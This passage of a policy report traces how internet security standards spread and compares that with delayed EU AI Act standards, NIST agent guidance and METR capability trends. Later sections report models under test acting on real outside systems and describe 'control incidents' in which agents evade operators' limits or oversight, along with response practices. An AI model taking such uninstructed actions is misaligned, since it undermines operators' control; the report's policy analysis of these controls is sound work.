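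Some start dates are launch dates because nobody recorded when use became widespread, so the lags measured from them are upper limits. HTTPS came within four years of the public web, but it took longer to be enforced than any other fix.

### Eight causes in order of weight

The ranking below is based on how many cases each cause fits and how serious the exceptions are. It is a judgement, since six cases are too few for statistical analysis.

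| | Cause | Cases that fit | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gatekeeper willing to penalise or to change a default | Content ID, later HTTPS, DMARC records, quantum-resistant key exchange | Early HTTPS: Facebook and Wikipedia moved before browsers penalised anyone |
| 2 | The adopter gains | Content ID was quick; email, caller ID and provenance, which mostly protect others, were slow | HTTPS spread although owners paid and visitors gained |
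| 3 | The fix works with existing uses | Key exchange was quick; email, caller ID and provenance were slow | Content ID spread although it catches lawful quotation |
| 4 | Low cost | HTTPS on small sites, key exchange | A DMARC record is one line, yet only 5.1% of popular domains had one after three years; Content ID was expensive and quick |
| 5 | A statutory deadline | Large phone carriers, US agencies' email | HTTPS, Content ID and key exchange spread without one; small carriers lagged despite one |
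| 6 | A shocking event | HTTPS on the largest sites | Caller ID: the signed share fell in the year after the fake Biden calls; provenance is still rare after years of deepfakes |
| 7 | Legal liability | Content ID | HTTPS and key exchange spread without it |
| 8 | Patents | Email in 2004 | Email after 2004: SPF escaped the dispute and still spread slowly |

Adoption could be slow even when a few large companies had the power to require a fix. Hotmail, Gmail and Yahoo held most of the mailboxes in a 2015 sample. Hu and colleagues suggested in 2018 that large providers might require records from sensitive domains, such as banks, but Google's DMARC rule for bulk senders came only in 2024. Google, Meta and TikTok sit on the provenance coalition's steering committee, but they do not penalise users for posting AI images that carry no mark.

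Gatekeepers also tended to wait until a penalty would hurt fewer people. More than half of Chrome's desktop page loads were encrypted before the browser showed its first warning label. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) puts DMARC adoption among the top 1.8 million domains at 29.1% in 2023, the year before the bulk-sender rules. Earlier adoption therefore made the penalties possible, and the penalties caused less of the overall adoption than the dates alone suggest. YouTube and Cloudflare had no reason to wait, because each could install its fix in its own system.

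Adoption can depend more on which networks move first than on how many do. Chan and colleagues simulated networks that adopt secure routing only if it protects a required share of their traffic from diversion. In one run, which began with the 25 best-connected networks already using it, nearly all the others followed if the required share was below 2.3%, and almost none did if it was higher. Adoption could spread at a much higher required share when the largest backbone providers went first than when government or university networks did, even with ten times as many of the latter. The model simplifies how companies decide, so the 2.3% is not a forecast, but every version they ran showed a sudden switch between almost no adoption and full adoption.

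Conflicts with existing uses slowed enforcement more than adoption. A domain owner can publish a DMARC record without disrupting mail, but a record that asks receivers to reject messages that fail authentication can break mailing lists. Content ID spread despite its errors because YouTube decided to use it and uploaders bore the consequences of its mistakes.

The price of a fix can also leave out most of its cost. In the Internet Architecture Board study *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) include retraining, changes to other tools and changes to a company's business model among the costs. Phone carriers face the last of these because they earn money from the volume of calls they handle, including illegal ones.

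Shocks helped most when a finished fix was available to someone who could use it alone. Edward Snowden's disclosures came eighteen years after Netscape began selling encryption, and Facebook made HTTPS its default within weeks. When spam surged in 2003, no design was finished, and the working group that tried to agree on one collapsed the next year. Wifi was a less dramatic change that may also have helped HTTPS. APNIC Labs' *Network Protocols and their Use*, an account of a 2019 workshop, attributes much of the demand for encryption to wifi, because people easily understood that others could listen in on a radio signal.

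Patents can stop a proposal, but removing them does little to speed one up. Thaler and Aboba write that the industry often prefers a technology without known patents even when it is technically inferior. One failed technology they describe, a system for bringing web pages to early mobile phones, required royalties on two patents. But WEP, the first encryption for wifi, spread widely even though its cipher was not open. It offered security when there was no alternative, and each network could switch it on independently.

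### Which part of the threshold each intervention moved

In the earlier invented example, adoption sustains itself once 50% of parties have joined. This threshold is f* = (c0 + c1 − b0) / (b1 + c1), and each intervention changed one or two of its terms. The sizes of the changes below are also invented.

| Intervention | Change in the example | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Free, automatic certificates | fixed cost c0 falls from 3 to 1 | 25% |
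| Chrome's labels, the bulk-sender rules, removal from the FCC's database | avoiding a penalty raises b0 from 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Browser features reserved for encrypted pages, advertising revenue for record labels | a reward raises b0 from 1 to 3 | 25% |
| A DMARC record that shows who has adopted | cost of dealing with non-adopters, c1, falls from 2 to 0 | 33% |
| Key exchange that browsers and hosts switch on for everyone | c0 and c1 both fall to 0 | none |
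| Old telephone equipment that drops half the signatures | benefit from others' adoption, b1, falls from 6 to 3 | 80% |

Ozment and Schechter use the term *bundling a complement* for rewarding adoption by tying a secure technology to something people already want. For example, site owners who wanted their pages to work offline had to use HTTPS first. Ozment and Schechter also warn that some parties lose by adopting even when society gains, so whoever imposes a mandate should compensate them or expect resistance. A domain whose users post to mailing lists would be one of these parties if it were required to ask receivers to reject mail that fails authentication.

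The last row of the table shows that a mandate can lose much of its effect when a flaw in the route often strips calls of their signatures. Signing is then less useful to everyone, so a larger share of carriers must sign before it is worthwhile.

### Where a penalty stops, adoption stops

The bulk-sender rules penalised senders only for lacking a DMARC record, and Berezin writes that the rules "demonstrably" failed to move domain owners from publishing a DMARC policy to enforcing it. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) write in *From Matrix to Metrics* that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all recommend, but do not require, that senders collect reports on failed mail. They cite earlier work that found reporting switched on at only 35–55% of domains with DMARC.

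Länge and colleagues also scanned the 100,000 most popular domains daily for eight months and found that owners were moving towards stricter settings. The share of strict policies that Berezin measured has fallen recently, but newcomers starting at "none" could explain that. So the rules left each owner to decide whether to go beyond the minimum, and some did.

A domain's owner can ask receivers to reject forged mail that uses the domain's own name but to take no action on forged mail that uses its subdomains. A forger can then write from an invented address such as john.doe@support.example.com, while a survey that checks only the main policy counts the domain as protected.

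Caller ID has the same pattern, since a carrier complies by signing, whether or not it has checked the caller.

Protection came sooner where somebody changed the default. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter complained that browsers still tried the unencrypted address first, even for sites that had installed HTTPS, and left users to notice the difference. Few people turned on Firefox's optional setting that required encryption, but in 2025 Firefox began trying the encrypted version first for everyone, without new error pages. Mozilla's *HTTPS-First in Firefox 136* (2025) reports that HTTPS requests rose by at least 1.5%, though seasonal changes in traffic affect such figures. The gain was modest because most sites had already moved to HTTPS, but users didn't have to do anything to get it.

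Some evidence suggests that mandates also reduced phishing. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* summarises an industry report in which countries with strict mandates had the largest falls. In the United States, the share of phishing emails that got through fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%. The US government's 2017 order covers only federal agencies, so the mailbox providers' 2024 rules are a more likely cause of a fall that began in 2023.

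### What the internet's engineers concluded

Thaler and Aboba compared successful and failed protocols and found that meeting a real need and giving early adopters some benefit before everyone else joined mattered most at the start. Technical quality mattered little. Protocols succeeded most easily when the people who had to install something also gained from it. Quantum-resistant key exchange and Content ID fit these findings well. DMARC meets a real need, but mainly for the people who receive the mail.

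Unsafe practices get a long start because attackers take an interest in a new protocol only once enough people use it, so security flaws rarely hold it back. The web had no protection for card numbers at first, and its designers dealt with the problem after the web had become popular, when any fix had to be retrofitted.

In the 2017 sequel, Thaler calls timelines "impossible to impose on uncoordinated transitions at the scale of the Internet" and prefers criteria, such as removing the old method once its use falls below a stated level. Google came close to this with HTTPS, warning about all unencrypted public sites only when few remained. Caller ID is a partial counterexample, because a fixed date worked fairly well for the seven largest American carriers, which a regulator could identify and fine, but much less well for thousands of small ones.

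The Internet Architecture Board held a workshop in 2019 on why protocols are used in ways their designers did not expect. Arkko and Hardie, in *Report from the IAB Workshop on Design Expectations vs. Deployment Reality*, conclude that perceived need is the main factor in adoption, and that "expecting people to recognize obvious virtues" is unlikely to work. Failures tended to occur where many parties depended on one another and early adopters gained no major advantage, and both conditions held for email authentication.

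The workshop also found that deployment is often easier when a few companies control it, and that regulators may prefer having only a few to talk to. The ranking is consistent with this, but this route to quick adoption has a drawback. Arkko and Hardie describe how spam defences work better for large mail providers and so encourage further concentration. The three IETF studies cover penalties less than the six cases justify, perhaps because the IETF publishes standards and cannot compel anyone to use them.

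### How far the comparison can be trusted

The six cases can't show how often an early standard prevents a harmful practice, because in all of them the practice was already common when a fix appeared. They also leave out some of the longest failures, such as the attempts to secure internet routing. Media provenance may be too new to judge, since Thaler and Aboba would wait five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure.

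The causes overlap in time, especially for HTTPS, where disclosures, free certificates, search rankings and browser labels arrived within four years. One could easily defend moving a cause up or down one place in the ranking, but not moving patents to the top.

Many of the figures come from organisations with something to sell or a record to defend. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025), who heads the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, writes that encrypted page loads rose from 39% to over 95% "in many parts of the world", though without claiming all the credit. Willison (2025), in *10th December 2025*, gives the same 39% starting point, from Let's Encrypt's statistics for Firefox, but an end point of about 80%.

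Different ways of counting explain many such gaps. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.9% of human traffic on Cloudflare's network was encrypted but only 94.59% of all traffic, which includes automated programs. For DMARC, the answer depends on how far down the popularity list one looks:

| Domains surveyed in 2026 | Publish DMARC | Ask for quarantine or rejection |
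|---|---|---|
| Top 1 million (Berezin) | about 46% | about 22% |
| Top 1.8 million (EasyDMARC) | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| 5.5 million (DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026)) | 30.4% | 12.8% |

The percentages in the six-case table are based on different units, such as signed phone calls, page loads and DNS records, so they can't be used to rank the cases. Only the large gaps between them mean much.

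### Whether entrenchment matters less than power

Arguably, fixes arrive when a practice hurts someone who can force a change, and the size of the installed base is mostly an excuse for delay. YouTube acted within three years because Viacom could sue it for a billion dollars. Robocalls mostly wasted households' time and money, and carriers kept accepting the calls.

APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, says that perceived needs drive deployment, "not virtue". Its best example is a recommendation that network operators block outgoing traffic with forged source addresses, which attackers use to knock other people's sites offline. By 2019 the advice was almost twenty years old, and operators ignored it about as much as they had at the start. Following it benefits other people, and APNIC Labs suggests that legal liability or insurance conditions might change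 operators' minds. It also describes the cheap, insecure webcams that attackers used to disrupt the domain name system in October 2016. Their makers could have built a new product safely but had no commercial reason to, so the lack of an incentive was enough to cause the harm without much entrenchment.

Email forgery had powerful victims, but they could not get it fixed quickly. They included banks and governments, and in 2004 financial companies were already pressing Microsoft for protection. They helped start the work, but forged mail still got through for many years, largely because the fixes would break forwarding and mailing lists that honest people relied on.

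The upgrade of quantum-vulnerable key exchange doesn't fit either explanation well. Thirty years of software depended on the old method, and nobody had publicly shown that a quantum computer had harmed anyone. The upgrade was quick because the old and new methods could run side by side and a few companies could turn on the new one for everyone else.

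## AI safety standards and the pace of AI capabilities

The first standard written for the European Union's AI Act took legal effect on 14 October 2026, three years and five months after the European Commission asked for a set of them. Most of the set is unfinished. By October, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### How a harmonised standard works

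The AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risks, keep logs and let people oversee the software, but the Act does not explain in technical detail how to do this. *Harmonised standards* supply the detail. The Commission requests them from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Experts from industry, universities and civil society draft them in a joint committee called JTC 21, which Commission officials attend as observers.

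Once a standard is ready, the Commission checks it against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a shift in the burden of proof. The authorities have to show that the ranking software breaks the law, whereas a vendor without the presumption has to show that it complies. Using the standard is voluntary, but the benefit doesn't depend on how many others use it, so in the adoption model a harmonised standard should spread fairly quickly once the legal duties apply.

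The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

### Deadlines that moved

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write AI standards by April 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. They missed the deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, although the two bodies had already told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would run into 2026.

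CEN and CENELEC then took unusual steps to speed up. On 30 September 2025 their technical board stopped registering new AI projects that did not come from the Commission's request, while acknowledging that some of these projects met a market need, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. In mid-October they shortened the procedure. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies and others comment on the draft, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and that a draft with a positive result at the enquiry would skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

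When a draft skips the vote, the drafters leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version. A known objection can therefore remain in the first version, which companies will build their procedures around. NIST's much slower competition for quantum-resistant cryptography gave reviewers time to break two promising candidates.

The first standard from the process was EN 18286, on quality management, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 12 July 2026. It took legal effect three months later, when the Commission published the reference. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that it "changes everything". The standard covers how a company governs, documents and controls its AI systems over their life. A vendor could follow it carefully and still sell software that ranks applicants badly, because the standards for accuracy and robustness are not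 finished.

The risk management standard is further behind. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), collected comments on the draft from May to July, and the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comments until 11 November. EN 18286 took about a year from its enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, the risk management standard would take effect between May and September 2027.

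### Moving the law to fit the standards

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them so that the standards would be in place first, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late standards and slow national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

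The deadline for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, is now 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The deadline for systems built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The deadlines for marking synthetic media moved much less.

The postponement also enlarges the installed base. The Act's grace period lets a type of high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline stay on sale without new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. A vendor that launches its ranking software in November 2027 can keep selling new copies indefinitely. The exemption may be short for software that vendors update often, since any significant design change ends it. It is more useful to makers of equipment that stays the same for years.

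Others have complained about how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, reports that a complainant asked the Commission in May 2025 which organisations JTC 21's experts worked for. The complainant also requested the minutes of JTC 21's Working Group 2, which is responsible for the risk management standard. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing names and minutes need not slow the drafting much, and it matters more now that a small group writes the latest drafts.

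The Commission has also proposed replacing the general law on European standards. The proposal aims to speed up standards work and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). OpenForum Europe welcomes it (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). Parliament and national governments still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for the current AI drafts.

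### Codes and frameworks in place of standards

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. In place of standards, the Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice. Companies can rely on the code to show compliance, but under the 2026 regulation the code gives no presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act.

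The code asks providers of the riskiest models to write their own "Safety and Security Framework". Under one of its commitments, providers must assign four roles within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting that one commitment and includes a checklist for companies. It appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the code.

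Several developers had frameworks before the code existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. In these frameworks, companies typically name dangerous capabilities, describe how they test for them and state what safeguards they will add when a model reaches them. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish a framework, and New York passed a similar one that December. California can fine developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

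None of these is a standard like those for email or HTTPS, because each company writes its own commitments. Two developers can both comply while testing for different dangers and setting different limits. The arrangement resembles the bulk-sender rules for email, which accept a DMARC policy of "none", but it is somewhat stricter because outsiders can check a company against its published promises. California's law also requires developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards, but few relevant ones exist yet.

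The best-known international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. The Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, so it requested what became EN 18286. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the first signs of that judgement to May 2024. A company that had already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore have to redo part of the work.

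### What NIST has published on agents

In the United States, NIST has concentrated on *agents*, AI systems that take actions instead of only answering questions. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from 17 February 2026, set out three lines of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. NIST asked for comments on agent security by March and on agent identity by April.

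The work that followed was mostly preparatory. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's blog, that agents need a strong system of identity. In October, Booth (2026) continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On 9 November, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems that is meant to inform later standards. Agreeing on terms first is sensible, but a developer can't yet implement anything from these documents the way a mail server implements SPF.

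The most practical document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in October. It gives ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Companies should put technical controls in place, prepare their staff, watch for unexpected activity and protect the monitoring itself. If something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence, shut the activity down and check the containment before letting agents resume. Finally, they should tell the people affected, the government and the public. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the same list for the trade press.

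The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around its operator's limits on the task or human oversight. Leaving a test network would count if the agent did so on its own initiative, but not if an attacker tricked it into leaving. This definition may prove more useful than the practices, which companies can interpret differently, because developers' incident reports are comparable only if they count the same thing. The agencies could produce the document quickly because they built on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance. They expect new technical solutions to change the details.

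### How far capability moved during the delay

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the estimated time it takes a skilled person. METR has the model attempt the tasks and, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

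*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Those two figures imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks.

The standards were due in August 2025, and most were still missing 15 months later. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 18-fold in 15 months (2^(15/3.6) ≈ 18). The table repeats the calculation for the postponed duties, and for the slower doubling time of seven months that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found for 2019–2025.

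| Delay | Months | Growth if time horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, August 2025 to November 2026 | 15 | 18-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 | 22-fold | 4.9-fold |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, August 2027 to August 2028 | 12 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |

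The last two rows lie mostly in the future and assume that the pace continues, which nobody can be sure of.

Time horizons cover a narrow range of work, mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks efficiently because the feedback is automatic. METR's November update added tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results there. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

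The 50% success rate is another reason for caution, because a company could not leave a task unsupervised if it failed half the time. The 2025 study found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time were about five times shorter. METR (2026) considers the 99% figure impossible to calculate with current tests, because it would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, almost all of them free of mistakes. The time horizon therefore gives hardly any information about rare failures, which safety standards largely exist to prevent.

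A model's potential for harm depends on what it can reach, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, so an 18-fold longer time horizon does not make it 18 times as dangerous. Some harmful tasks, such as forging an email, take only a minute. The growth in time horizons also has little to do with many of the products that the delayed standards cover. Software for ranking job applicants may be much the same in 2026 as in 2025, unless its maker has rebuilt it around a general-purpose model. The mismatch between capabilities and standards is greatest for general-purpose models, which METR tests and for which no harmonised standard is in preparation.

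The longer those models can work, the more they can do before anyone checks, which is the situation that the ten American practices address. Tests also go out of date as time horizons grow. At METR's reported pace, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 corresponds to about an hour and a half in August 2025. A standard whose hardest test was a few hours' work would probably have stopped distinguishing between the best models within those 15 months.

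### Practices that are already entrenched

Agents have meanwhile come into ordinary use. NIST's February announcement described agents that manage email and calendars and shop for goods. By August, Fisher wrote that businesses and customers were "rapidly deploying agents".

An agent that shops or answers mail often works through its owner's account. The shop sees the owner's login and can't tell whether a person or a program is placing the order, or whether the owner approved it. It can accept every login and risk letting through orders that nobody wanted, or block whatever looks automated and lose honest customers. Ozment and Schechter's Bob faces a similar choice with his unsigned mail.

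A likely fix is to give each agent its own credentials with limited permissions, so that an agent could, for example, read mail but not delete it. But agents' owners gain little from such credentials until shops and mail services accept them, and those services gain little from accepting them until agents have them. The same kind of two-sided problem held back email authentication. The installed base also grows with every service that gets used to agents logging in as their owners.

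Developers also let agents use the live internet during tests, partly because people will use them there. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed that models under test had acted on real outside systems. In some cases Anthropic had told the model that the test was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites. It judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

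No standard required this, and no other company had to agree. In the adoption model, cutting a test off from the internet has no adoption threshold, since the company that does it gets the full benefit immediately. The company also bears the drawback itself, because tests without the internet are less realistic. But the suspension binds only Anthropic, which can lift it at any time, and a competitor can go on testing as before. A common rule would be most useful here for reaching developers that have not had an embarrassing incident or have not noticed one.

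*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations. In the email, web and telephone cases, enforcement came years after somebody had published a fix. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission can already impose fines, but it has no harmonised standard to compare a developer's testing against. It would have to argue from the general wording of the Act and from a voluntary code.

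## When to write AI safety standards: the arguments for acting early and for waiting

The lack of a standard for general-purpose AI models is an example of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

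In his law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson considers the dilemma real but not disabling. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to control emissions, and the controls then largely caught up. Parson adds that catching up later counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Email forgery as a whole meets that condition, since better checks reduce forgery once they are in place, but harvested web traffic does not, because a later standard cannot protect traffic that someone has already recorded.

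### The gap between research and investment

*A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols*, a passage from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook on computer networks, gives an account, well known among network engineers, of when to write a standard. A new subject attracts a burst of research, the activity dies down, and then companies invest billions of dollars. The right time to write a standard is the lull between the research and the investment. Drafters who start before the research is finished write bad standards, and companies ignore standards begun after they have invested. If the lull is very short, the investment may overwhelm the drafters.

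Tanenbaum's example is OSI, a family of network standards that many experts in 1989 expected to become dominant worldwide. Research universities were already using the rival TCP/IP protocols, which the internet still runs on. Computer makers didn't want to support a second set until they had to, so each waited for another to go first and none did.

The textbook credits this picture, "the apocalypse of the two elephants", to David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect in the 1980s. Clark's web page, *David Clark*, lists the phrase under "Oddities" with the comment "I never said that", but the idea seems to be his. The computer designer Gordon Bell (2004), in ACM Queue, quotes Clark describing standards work as a "boring trough between two exciting peaks", where investors trample the drafters from behind.

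Clark had used elephants differently in *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992), a talk to the IETF, where they stood for distant dangers such as poor security. It was hard to know how much to fear them. Clark thought that such dangers get worse slowly and that people adjust. For security, the slide on current plans read, "Leave security at end point. Pray."

The six cases only partly support the picture of the lull. Netscape released its encryption within four years of the public web, about as close to the lull as any of them, but most page loads were still unencrypted twenty years later. The provenance coalition published its specification months before image generators reached the public, but hardly any news photographs carry its credentials. Quantum-resistant key exchange came decades after the investment, yet it spread in a few years. Good timing probably helps people agree on one design, but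 it doesn't make them use it.

For general-purpose AI there may be no lull, since companies are selling the models while researchers are still working out how to test them. The European drafters who skipped a formal vote to save time were working under the pressure Clark described.

### What a wrong choice costs

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David explained how a choice can outlast the reasons for it. By his account, the keyboard's inventor arranged the letters to reduce jamming in an early typewriter. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming altogether. But typing teachers had adopted QWERTY for the new method of touch typing. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, typists learned it because offices used it, and by the mid-1890s the industry was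 settling on it. David concluded that competition had standardised the industry "prematurely" on the wrong system.

This is *path dependence*, in which early events, some of them accidental, go on shaping the outcome after conditions have changed. Another economist, W. Brian Arthur, showed the mechanism with invented payoffs, which Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*:

| Previous adopters of the same technique | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
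|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technique A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from technique B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person to choose gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so picks A. That makes A slightly better for the next person while B stays at 4. Everyone ends up with A, although B would have been much better for a large group.

A sponsor could pay early adopters to choose B. The first would need 6 units, the second 5.7, and so on down to zero, for a total of 63 units across twenty people. If the sponsor waits until 90 people have chosen A, the next person would need 15 units, and the sponsor would have to pay fifty people before B became as attractive as A. The total would then be 382.5 units, about six times as much.

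Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both the keyboard story and the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. According to Puffert, they showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) also calls the belief that QWERTY is inferior a misconception.

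Liebowitz and Margolis's theoretical objection matters more for safety standards. If people can foresee that B is better, its supplier can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. In Arthur's example, the gains from B cover the 63 units by the 41st adopter. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that if nobody steps in, the switch would cost more than it is worth, so the apparently inferior outcome is the best one available.

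Puffert replies that the interesting cases involve imperfect foresight, where nobody knows early enough that the alternative standard is better. Google's 2024 rules for bulk senders are roughly the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis would predict, since Google owned the inboxes and benefited from cleaner mail. But the rules came nine years after DMARC, and the people cheated by forgers in those years had no way to pay millions of domain owners to adopt it sooner.

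The choice between acting early and waiting can be put in the same terms. Let E be the cost of getting people to adopt a standard early, L the cost of doing it late, and p the chance that the early standard is right. If it is wrong, somebody has to pay for the late fix anyway, plus W, the extra cost of undoing the mistake. Acting early is cheaper on average when

E + (1 − p)(L + W) < L, which rearranges to p > (E + W) / (L + W)

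With E = 63 and L = 382.5, acting early is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above about 16%, provided a mistake costs nothing to undo. If undoing it costs as much as the late fix, the chance must be above about 58%. The formula somewhat overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that a late standard is always right and ignores the harm people suffer while they wait. Advocates of early standards mostly argue that L is large, while their opponents mostly argue that p is small and W is large.

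### The argument for early standards

The argument has three premises:

1. Without a standard, people come to depend on unsafe practices.
2. Fixes cost more once people depend on those practices.
3. People come to depend on AI practices faster than on earlier ones.

It follows that drafters should start before they know everything they would like to know.

All six cases support the claim that people come to depend on unsafe practices, but this report covers only standards that came late, so its cases could hardly show anything else. Parson describes a case in which scientists took precautions early. When biologists began combining DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, some feared that an engineered organism might escape and spread. Researchers in the field paused the experiments, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. They were few and knew one another,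 and most depended on public funding. Parson concedes that luck may have mattered as much as good management.

Late fixes were harder for email, where mailing lists had come to depend on altering messages, and for photographs, which nobody can sign retrospectively. But HTTPS became cheaper to adopt once Let's Encrypt offered free certificates, and key exchange was easy to replace after thirty years. Waiting tends to make a fix technically easier but makes it harder to persuade independent parties to change together, so the claim that late fixes are harder is strongest for practices that involve many parties.

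Evidence that AI becomes entrenched faster than earlier technologies is limited. METR measures rapid growth in what AI can do, not in how much people depend on it. Developers also replace their own models often, so no single model has much time to become indispensable.

In David's account of typewriters, by the 1890s a manufacturer could change a keyboard cheaply but typists could not easily relearn one, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists. AI models are like the machines, and the services and habits that grow up around them are like the typists. A developer can retrain a model, but once thousands of shops have arranged their checkouts around agents that log in as their owners, ending that practice means changing every shop. The case for acting early is much stronger for standards on how agents identify themselves to others than for standards on how developers test models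 in-house.

ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in European standards work, made a related argument against the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules. It told the Commission that harmonised standards are voluntary aids and "not a precondition for legal obligations", that companies are used to regulations whose standards are still being developed, and that the risks exist today. ANEC takes part in drafting the AI standards, and it blamed the delays partly on inefficient management and on "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain.

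ANEC is right that duties can start before standards are ready, as they did under the EU's copyright directive. But smaller video sites were then judged against the filters that large companies already ran. Enforcing the AI Act without standards would probably have had a similar effect, with the largest vendors' practices defining what counts as adequate.

### The argument for waiting

The opposite argument also has three premises:

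1. Nobody can yet measure AI safety well enough to standardise it.
2. Early rules fix the wrong thing.
3. Companies will treat compliance as a formality.

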